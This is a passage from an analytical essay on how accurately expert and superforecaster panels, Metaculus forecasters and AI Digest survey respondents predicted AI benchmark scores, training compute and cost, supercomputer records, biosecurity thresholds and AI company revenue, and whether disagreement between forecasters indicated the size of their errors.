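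Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It would be less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

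Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* had more mundane explanations. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the reasoning behind a forecast was no longer fresh. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Attrition probably contributed too. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so many superforecasters must have had few opponents left to argue with.

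### How surprising the AI results were

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Three of the AI questions were about the best scores in 2024 on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension with long texts. A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

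Participants had answered such questions with percentiles, and a curve drawn through them gives a probability for any range of outcomes. The chance of any exact score is close to zero, so the probability assigned to the outcome is best understood as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, of a gold medal at least as early.

On MATH, for example, the AI experts' median was 80 percent and their 95th percentile was 95. A bell curve with those two values has a standard deviation of about 9 points. The experts' probability for the MATH result was 21.4 percent, which on this curve is the chance of a score above roughly 87, so their median was apparently about 7 points too low. The same conversion works for the other questions even without the original percentiles. The last two columns of the table give each miss in standard deviations of the group's own distribution.

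| Outcome | Experts' probability (%) | Superforecasters' probability (%) | Experts' miss | Superforecasters' miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| MMLU score | 25 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but by these figures they were not wildly wrong. The experts' 90 percent ranges, which leave 5 percent on each side, contained all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' contained three. The middle half of the superforecasters' distribution, which leaves 25 percent on each side, contained none of the outcomes. The middle half of the experts' distribution contained the QuALITY outcome, and the MMLU outcome fell exactly on its edge.

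These comparisons measure the misses against the uncertainty the forecasters stated, which is a fairer yardstick than the distance between their medians. They also allow a rough test of calibration. If a group's distributions were well calibrated, the probabilities in the table would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The superforecasters' three benchmark figures add up to only 36.6 percent. For three independent questions, the chance of a total that low is

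0.366³ / 6 ≈ 0.8 percent

and for the experts, whose figures add up to 89.9 percent, it is about 12 percent. But scores on language benchmarks tend to rise together. If the three errors were really a single error, the superforecasters' average of 12 percent would be a surprise of about one in eight, and the experts' average of 30 percent would be no surprise at all. The superforecasters therefore look overconfident, though perhaps only mildly, and the case against the experts is weak.

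The Olympiad question doesn't belong in that test, because it had no closing date and has an answer only because AI won gold early.

### What the gap between the groups revealed

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about all four AI results, and both groups were wrong in the same direction each time. The outcome was therefore always further from one group's forecast than the two forecasts were from each other. In the table's units, the gap between the groups was about 0.5 to 0.8, while their average miss ranged from 0.5 for QuALITY to 1.7 for the Olympiad. QuALITY had by far the smallest miss, even though its gap was larger than the Olympiad's.

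Four questions are too few to rule out a relation between the gap and the miss, especially since each group's miss is measured in that group's own standard deviations. Across these four, though, the gap varied little while the size of the miss varied a lot.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. The institute had asked them what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air.

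| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, dollars per kilogram | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Again both medians were on the same side of the outcome, but this time both groups expected too much progress. On hydrogen, their forecasts differed by a factor of 1.3, while the actual cost was 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. On carbon capture, their forecasts differed by a factor of 1.9 and were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Both the gap and the errors were larger on carbon capture, so the size of the gap might have helped someone guess which forecast to trust less. But the gaps were smaller than the errors on both questions, so they would have been useless as margins of error.

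This is because, under the common-error model, the two groups share part of their error, which cancels out when one group's median is subtracted from the other's. Combining the groups' forecasts helps only with the errors that differ between them.

The gap did reflect a persistent difference in outlook. The experts expected both AI and climate technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. They also expected training large AI models to cost more. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $60 million for experts and $35 million for superforecasters. The experts' outlook made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference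 that chance could easily explain.

The institute highlighted these AI and climate questions because they were surprising, so counting only these overstates how often both groups were wrong on the same question. A fair count would require the medians for all 38 questions.

### The narrower range was the better one

On MATH, the AI experts gave more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did to the score that AI achieved, even though the gap between the experts' median and 95th percentile was smaller. The experts' range was centred higher, which mattered more than its width. Hypermind's crowd had forecast badly with steady agreement and narrow ranges, but the MATH result shows that the group with the narrower range is not always the less reliable one.

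The 100 percent ceiling explains some of the difference in width, since a group with a median of 80 has at most 20 points of room above it, while a group with a median of 60 has 40. The widths would be more informative about the forecasters if the scores were first converted to a scale without a ceiling, such as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

The superforecasters' initial forecasts had been much worse. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55 percent, less than 5 points above the record that Google's Minerva had just set. Many had probably not heard of Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage, after some participants had cited that result and Hypermind's failure to foresee it. So the tournament did change minds when someone could cite a published number, which no one could do for the long-run questions.

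A year later, forecasters on Metaculus, who could see more recent results, gave a 25 percent chance that the score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile and a 15 percent chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50 and 30 percent. Outcomes should exceed the 95th percentile of well-calibrated forecasts only 5 percent of the time on average. According to the institute's figures, the scores stayed below both groups' 95th percentiles, so the Metaculus forecasts had made both groups look worse than they turned out to be.

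### The median of everyone and two simple rules

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84 percent of the others. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

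Taking the median improved the forecast, which shows that much of the disagreement was individual error that partly cancels, as expected from the identity for squared errors. The participants' disagreement was therefore useful for improving the forecast, though it gave little indication of how far the improved forecast would miss.

The median forecast still did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that it beat a second rule, which assumed no change, and individual forecasters beat neither. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do best under these conditions. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted Minerva's 50.3 percent and missed by about 37 points, roughly five times the experts' error. The average over 38 questions therefore doesn't show the large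 differences between subjects, and a simple rule's good overall score is not a reason to use it for AI.

### Biosecurity experts and a threshold already crossed

The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. Tests run with SecureBio then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

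The participants' forecasts were off by at least five years, and including generalists did not correct the error. The mistake was partly about what AI could already do. No one surveyed had a measurement of this, so they had to guess the starting point as well as the speed of progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers ran the tests because the experts had attached so much importance to the threshold. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI reached the threshold.

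The survey asked about several capabilities, and by July 2025 AI had reached one of them and probably a second. The others could still arrive later than forecast, but as with the Olympiad, only early arrivals could be counted as errors by then. A five-year error on one threshold is good evidence that these forecasters didn't know the current state of AI, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate AI in general.

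A later trial is a reason for caution about that broader conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how access to language models would affect novices' success at basic laboratory work. The median forecasts were that 27 percent of novices with access and 12 percent of those with only the internet would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

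| Median forecast of success (%) | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16 | 8 |
| Virologists | 40 | 30 |
| Result of the trial | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The trial's results are imprecise because it had only 153 participants, and only four or five in each group can have succeeded. Even so, a true success rate of 27 percent with language models would be very hard to reconcile with these results. The same kinds of people had underestimated AI on a written test but overestimated it in the laboratory. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had made a similar pair of errors about language and robots.

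### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe?

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would indicate whose long-run forecasts to trust. They sorted participants by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk from the main threats by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

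A weak correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about AI risk was almost unavoidable. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two camps make nearly the same short-run forecasts, they will be about equally accurate, whichever is right about the long run. A better test would use questions that the camps disagree on and that will have answers soon.

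Luck weakens the correlation further. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for 30 percent of the variation in participants' accuracy scores and chance for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear in the data as

0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16

With 169 people, random error can shift a correlation by up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed such a relationship.

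The AI experts, who were more worried, did better than the superforecasters on questions about AI, which are arguably the only ones relevant to AI risk. But that result rests on a few related benchmarks, and it concerns how fast AI will advance, whereas most of the dispute seems to be about what happens afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar found that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Assuming the same rapid progress only reduced the gap from about ninefold to sixfold.

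The laboratory trial gives no clearer guidance. The participants who best predicted its results put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel, a small difference relative to the spread of individual answers. Three months later, after learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts, 65 of the 77 answered again. Thirty left their risk estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the range of the middle half of answers narrowed considerably. The two sides in the XPT showed no comparable convergence after four months of argument, but Parry and colleagues cannot separate the effect of learning the trial's results from the effect of seeing the other forecasts.

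## Forecasts of computing power and training cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasts of training compute and its cost are easier to score than many other AI forecasts because nobody has to judge whether a machine has mastered a task such as laundry, and there is no upper limit of 100 percent to push the answers close together. Both quantities have also grown fairly steadily for years, so a simple extension of the trend is a natural baseline for judging the forecasts.

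Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the outcome is usually an estimate by Epoch AI. If the developer discloses the size of the model and of its training data, the calculation is simple, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

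6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

### Why the misses must be ratios

The XPT's superforecasters expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million worth of computing. A run in 2023 had already cost about $178 million. The forecast was about $143 million too low, but dollars are a poor measure of error for a quantity that more than doubles every year. Measuring error in dollars also makes low forecasts look better, because a forecast that is too low cannot miss by more than the outcome. Forecasts of $17.8 million and $1.78 billion would both have been wrong by a factor of ten, but the higher one would have missed by ten times as many dollars.

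Logarithms treat the two equally. The superforecasters' miss in factors of ten is

log₁₀(178/35) = log₁₀ 5.09 ≈ 0.71

The experts' median was $60 million, which missed the outcome by 0.47 on a log₁₀ scale. The gap between the two groups was log₁₀(60/35), or 0.23. If we take logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome, the common-error model works as before, except that L now represents a factor by which the whole panel is wrong.

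Ratios also show how misses grow with the horizon. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and a forecaster expects a factor of h, the miss after T years, in factors of ten, is

T × log₁₀(g/h)

If costs triple every year, someone who expects them to double will be too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three. The gap between two forecasters who disagree about the growth rate widens in the same way.

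### The largest AI experiment by the end of 2024

The XPT question covered every experiment up to the end of 2024, so the outcome was at least $178 million. The superforecasters' median was therefore too low by a factor of at least 5.1 and the experts' by at least 3.0, although the two medians differed by a factor of only 1.7. The superforecasters' 90 percent range was little better than this gap as a guide to the size of the errors. It ended at about $70 million, and the outcome was at least 2.5 times that.

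Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, noted that training costs had already exceeded the superforecasters' median forecast by July 2023, nine months after the tournament closed.

Hadshar also collected the teams' arguments for low forecasts. Several thought that costs had stopped rising. One team estimated that Google's PaLM and AlphaZero, a game-playing system several years older, each cost around $10 million. Another calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Other teams pointed to spending cuts at Meta and Google, or expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models. One argued that a shortage of training data would keep models small, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's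 Chinchilla. GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 36 times as many as Chinchilla's.

Given what was public in 2022, it was reasonable to argue that spending would stay flat because training costs had plateaued. But the forecasters all relied on the same few published costs, just as Hypermind's forecasters had relied on the same few MATH scores, and a few data points were weak evidence that the plateau would continue.

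Outside the tournament, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had predicted in 2020 that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, although by 2022 she considered this less likely. Her figure was 29 times the superforecasters' median for 2024, and the known costs lay between the two. The gap between Cotra and the superforecasters gave a much better indication of how wrong the forecasts could be than the gap between the tournament's two groups. One team said its main split was between participants who followed Cotra and those who applied a modest multiple to current costs. The experts had also started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, but they lowered them during the debates, which reduced the disagreement and made the experts less accurate.

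The forecasts for later years imply slow growth in spending on the largest experiment. Between 2024 and 2050, the superforecasters' range implies growth of 6.4 to 11 percent a year, and the experts' range implies 5.7 to 19.5 percent. Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 percent. Hadshar cautions that these ranges are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's is an 80 percent interval, while the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th.

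The difference is still too large for the method to explain. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. On the superforecasters' median path, spending doubles every 8.4 years and reaches about $300 million in 2050. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) reports that by July 2026 the most expensive training run had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

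The participants also misjudged how much computing a dollar would buy. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the current figure was outside their 90 percent range. Some forecasters had used old data and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did.

### Two opposite misses for 2025

In late 2022 Metaculus ran a tournament in which people forecast 30 statistics from the website Our World in Data for five dates between 2023 and 2122. Nearly 20 professional forecasters, from the most accurate 2 percent on the platform, answered 20 of the questions, while members of the public could answer all of them. Metaculus's report gives the median of the professionals' forecasts and a combination of the public's forecasts weighted toward people with better records.

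| | Professionals | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by 2023, operations | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest training run by 2025, operations | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Fastest supercomputer in 2025, operations per second | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The training outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 was the largest known model when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025. The professionals' forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 17 and the public's by a factor of 7.6, while the two forecasts differed from each other by a factor of 2.3.

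The professionals expected training compute to double about every ten months for the next few years. Minerva, the largest known run in mid-2022, used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2025, which is between the two forecasts.

Extrapolating a simple trend would have been much more accurate. Hadshar cites an analysis that put the doubling time at about six months, and seven such doublings from Minerva give 3.5 × 10²⁶, too low by a factor of only 1.4. But the result depends heavily on which trend one picks. An older analysis by OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would have given a forecast about 18 times too high. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* puts the growth in record compute at a factor of 4.9 a year, or a doubling about every five months.

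Most of the error came from a jump soon after the forecasters made their forecasts, much as a single system had upset the forecasts for MATH. About 70 percent of the miss for 2025, measured in factors of ten, had appeared by the end of 2023. If actual growth had been steady and the forecasters had only chosen too low a rate, about a third would have appeared by then.

Unlike the previous forecasts, those for supercomputers in the same tournament erred by being too high. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026) takes its figures from the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. The record was 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022 and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in November 2025, when the American machine El Capitan held it. The professionals' and the public's forecasts differed by only 10 percent, but both were more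 than double the actual record.

The professionals' median was 4.1 × 10¹⁸, but their comments pointed to a lower number. They named El Capitan and another American machine, Aurora, as the likely record holders. One wrote that these machines were designed for a theoretical peak of a little over 2 × 10¹⁸ and would probably fall short of that on the benchmark. They also thought the much faster machines planned in the United States were unlikely to be running by 2025.

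A forecast of the supercomputer performance record is easy to derive from past growth. One professional forecaster multiplied the 2022 record by 1.53 a year for the median, the average rate since 2011, and by 1.74 a year for the 75th percentile, the average since 1993. These rates give 3.9 × 10¹⁸ and 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 2025. For the most distant dates, the same forecaster used a rate of 1.3 for the 25th percentile, which would still have given 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. The record actually grew by a factor of 1.18 a year, so past growth was a bad guide to supercomputer performance over those three years, though it was a good guide to training compute.

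General optimism or pessimism about technology cannot explain both misses. Some professionals expected the AI race to increase spending on faster supercomputers. The money seems to have gone mainly into AI companies' own data centres, which added computing power for training but do not necessarily appear on the TOP500 list.

The professionals and the public disagreed more on the question with the larger forecast error. But the typical error, measured in factors of ten, was three times the gap between the two groups for training compute and nine times the gap for supercomputers, so nobody could have calculated a margin of error from the gap.

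### The most expensive run of 2023

The $178 million figure is the outcome of a question on which the forecasters did well. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened on 19 June 2023 and covered several years. The first year to have an answer must have been 2023, because the answer was available by December 2024 and no other year had ended since the question opened. Seventeen people made forecasts. Metaculus gives their combined median as $127.7 million, with a middle half from $60.3 million to $213.7 million. The outcome was inside that range and 1.4 times the median.

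The top of the range was 3.5 times the bottom, which is fairly wide for a forecast made at most six months ahead. A pooled range is also an easier test to pass than the spread of medians. But the forecast did not succeed mainly because its range was wide. If the XPT's superforecasters had put an equally wide range around their median of $35 million, its upper quartile would have been $59 million, far below the outcome.

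The Metaculus forecasters had a better starting point than those in the XPT, which closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Metaculus question opened, GPT-4 was three months old and the rush to invest in AI was well under way. The short horizon must have helped too, but horizon alone does not distinguish the accurate forecasts from the inaccurate ones. The Metaculus tournament's forecasts of training compute for 2023 were made only about a year ahead, and they were too low by factors of 7.7 and 3.8. Most of the failed forecasts of training compute and cost came before the surge in investment.

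These failures are not independent evidence, because a training run's cost is its compute divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. An unexpected surge in spending therefore raises cost and compute together.

The later years of the Metaculus cost question show another way spread can mislead. For the nearest of the three unresolved years, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from $222 million to $566 million, a factor of 2.5. For the furthest, it ran from $919 million to about $1 billion, a factor of less than 1.1. The forecasters can hardly have been more certain about the more distant year. The answer scale ended at $1 billion, which imposed a ceiling on cost forecasts like the one benchmark scores inherently have.

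### When the outcome is itself an estimate

The estimated cost of a training run depends on the method of calculation, even after the forecast date has passed. Cottier and colleagues used two methods for the final training run. One spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the cost of energy. The other multiplies the hours of chip use by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider, and gives figures about twice as high on average. The rental method put the cost of Gemini Ultra at around $190 million, so the $178 million in the Metaculus question probably comes from a similar calculation.

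The table shows how much the misses would change if the true figures were half as large.

| Forecast | Miss as recorded | Miss if the outcome were half |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, cost by 2024 | 5.1 times too low | 2.5 times too low |
| XPT experts, cost by 2024 | 3.0 times too low | 1.5 times too low |
| Metaculus professionals, compute by 2025 | 17 times too low | 8.6 times too low |
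| Metaculus public, compute by 2025 | 7.6 times too low | 3.8 times too low |
| Metaculus forecasters, cost in 2023 | 1.4 times too low | 1.4 times too high |

The compute forecasts still miss by a wide margin. The superforecasters' cost forecast also still misses, because $89 million is above the top of their range. The experts' cost forecast now misses by a modest amount, less than the gap between the two groups. Whether the successful forecast was too low or too high depends on the method, but the outcome falls within the middle half either way.

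Estimates of compute also involve judgment. The company Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4. By Epoch AI's figures, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 10²⁵ operations because it outperformed a predecessor that had used that much.

The recorded cost of the most expensive training run can also rise years later. Poleg notes that Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, so a new estimate may show that an earlier run was the most expensive of its time. The same can happen when a secret run becomes known. Cotra expected the most expensive run to be unreleased and to cost two to eight times as much as the largest released run, and the XPT question counted unreleased runs. Forecasts that were too low may therefore have missed by more than the published figures show.

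Metaculus handled revisions in its tournament by scoring forecasts against the earliest credible figure from Our World in Data and ignoring later changes. This keeps scores fixed, but a forecast can score well by matching a first estimate that was wrong. Other questions are never scored. In January 2025, Metaculus (2024) annulled a question about whether training would pass a certain amount of compute, an outcome its forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. Annulled questions can't be used to compare the spread of forecasts with their error, and they are likely to be the ones on which the facts were hardest to establish.

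## The 2025 AI forecasting survey

At the end of 2024, when many people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled, the website AI Digest invited forecasts of AI benchmark results, revenue and public opinion as of 31 December 2025. The same people answered questions on all three topics. Because all the forecasts looked about a year ahead, differences in horizon cannot explain any link between how much the forecasters disagreed and how wrong they were.

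Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, who could skip any question. By Epoch AI's count, 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People who chose to respond through these channels probably disagree less with one another than AI researchers as a whole do, so the spread of their forecasts partly reflects who heard about the survey.

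### Seven medians and their outcomes

The last column divides each miss by the change that the median respondent expected, since the questions have different units.

| Measure | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss as % of expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming problems, % solved | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | 22 |
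| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests, % solved | 35 | 62 | 82 | 74 |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks, % solved | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 35 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems, % solved | 2, later 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 2 to 4 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, billions of dollars a year | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 127 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem, % | about 0.4 | 2 | 0.625 | 86 |

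The revenue figures are annualised, which means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Out-of-date baselines probably contributed to two of the largest misses. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same 27-point rise from the correct baseline, they would have forecast 72 percent, which would have halved the miss. Epoch AI found other reasons in the explanations that a few dozen people gave. Some respondents ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

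The revenue baseline was also too low, because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion instead of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline that respondents saw, whereas revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.75. The miss therefore splits into two factors:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

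By this calculation, the old baseline and the unexpected growth mattered about equally. Epoch AI considers the growth more important, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The calculation assumes that respondents made their forecasts by multiplying the baseline. Some may have started instead from OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which the survey quoted. A newer baseline would have helped those respondents less.

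Confusion between annualised revenue and the year's total is a less likely explanation. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and two the total. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, did misread the question. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalls forecasting about $17 billion, close to the companies' actual total revenue for 2025. But Cotra had probably reached that number by multiplying the annualised baseline, in which case the misreading did not affect the forecast.

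Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The organisers counted all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. The third question accounts for almost two thirds of that score, and the decision to count it as having happened was close. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave it unresolved, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the score would improve to 0.14.

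### How o3 moved the whole panel

The FrontierMath median missed by only 0.7 points, but much of that accuracy came from when the survey opened and closed. In late December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

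Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 percent below the final score before o3 and about 10 percent above it afterwards. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24 percent had already exceeded the earlier median. The median was therefore about 11 percent among early respondents and about 51 percent among later ones. In the common-error model, L rose from about −30 to about +10 within weeks because OpenAI published o3's score.

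The combined median fell between the two groups. Suppose a third of the panel answered early and nearly all of them forecast below 40. Then only a quarter of the later respondents would need to forecast below 40 for half of the whole panel to do so, and the published median would be roughly the lower quartile of the forecasts made after the o3 announcement. If the survey had closed before the announcement, the consensus would have been 30 points too low, and if it had opened afterwards, 10 points too high.

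The same figures give an estimate of the spread. Two groups centred on 11 and 51, with a third and two thirds of the panel, contribute a variance of

(1/3) × (2/3) × 40² ≈ 356

Among the later respondents, the lower quartile was about 11 points below the median, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points if the answers followed a bell curve. If the early answers were equally scattered, the standard deviation for the whole panel was about 25 points, and more than half of the variance came from when people answered. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore between people who had seen the news and people who had not.

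The later respondents also shared a new source of error. OpenAI had measured the 24 percent itself, but the survey's organisers used Epoch AI's evaluations for the final score, and Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7 percent. Epoch AI's reviewer was even more optimistic and wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50 percent by December. A later start did not guarantee a better forecast, as the experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues looked only half a year ahead and were still 9.7 points too low.

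Prediction market traders were no better at predicting the answer. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* copied the question but used new answer ranges because AI had already exceeded expectations. At one point, traders gave a 57 percent chance to a score below 35 and only a 9 percent chance to the range from 40 to 45, which contained the outcome.

### Did the individual ranges contain the outcome?

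Respondents could add an 80 percent range to each forecast, and between 35 and 39 percent of those who answered a question gave a valid one.

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0 |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6 |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8 |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5 |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0 |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0 |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7 |

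If ranges of this kind were well calibrated, the shares would average about 80 percent over many unrelated questions. Persistently higher shares (over-coverage) mean that people give wider ranges than they need, and persistently lower shares (under-coverage) mean that they are too sure of themselves. The seven shares average 77 percent, close to the target.

The shares for single questions are much weaker evidence about calibration. The 111 revenue ranges all concerned the same outcome and shared a common error, so a share of 57.7 percent is not the overwhelming evidence of overconfidence that it would be from 111 independent trials. Suppose that common and individual errors have the same standard deviation and that everybody gives a perfectly calibrated 80 percent range. Then 93 percent of the ranges contain the outcome when the common error is zero, 79 percent when it is one standard deviation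 from zero, and 43 percent when it is two. Perfectly calibrated people could therefore have produced every figure in the table.

The 85.8 percent figure for OSWorld is probably too high. Epoch AI first published an outcome of 66.3 percent and later revised it to 72.6 percent, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The note on the revision mentions only the score, so the 85.8 percent probably refers to the old outcome. Any range that ended between the two scores would now count as a miss. OSWorld's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web.

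The RE-Bench outcome may instead be too low. The score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks.

Panelists who volunteered a range may also have thought harder about the question than the two thirds who did not, so the good average coverage of their ranges may not extend to the rest of the panel.

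### Disagreement and the size of the misses

Epoch AI plots the answers to each question but tabulates only the medians, so the spread of answers has to be estimated indirectly. One source of evidence is coverage, the share of respondents' ranges that contained the actual result. A range can miss the result because the consensus was wrong or because the respondent was far from the consensus. The consensus was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, so nearly all the misses there must have come from differences between respondents. If answers follow a bell curve and all ranges are equally wide, the coverage figures imply that the standard deviation of the answers was about 0.85 times the typical respondent's own standard deviation on RE-Bench, and 1.08 times on FrontierMath.

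The table shows each consensus miss divided by the estimated standard deviation of the answers. This ratio gives a rough ranking of the questions with larger misses.

| Question | Miss divided by spread |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Cybench | 0.5 to 1.0 |
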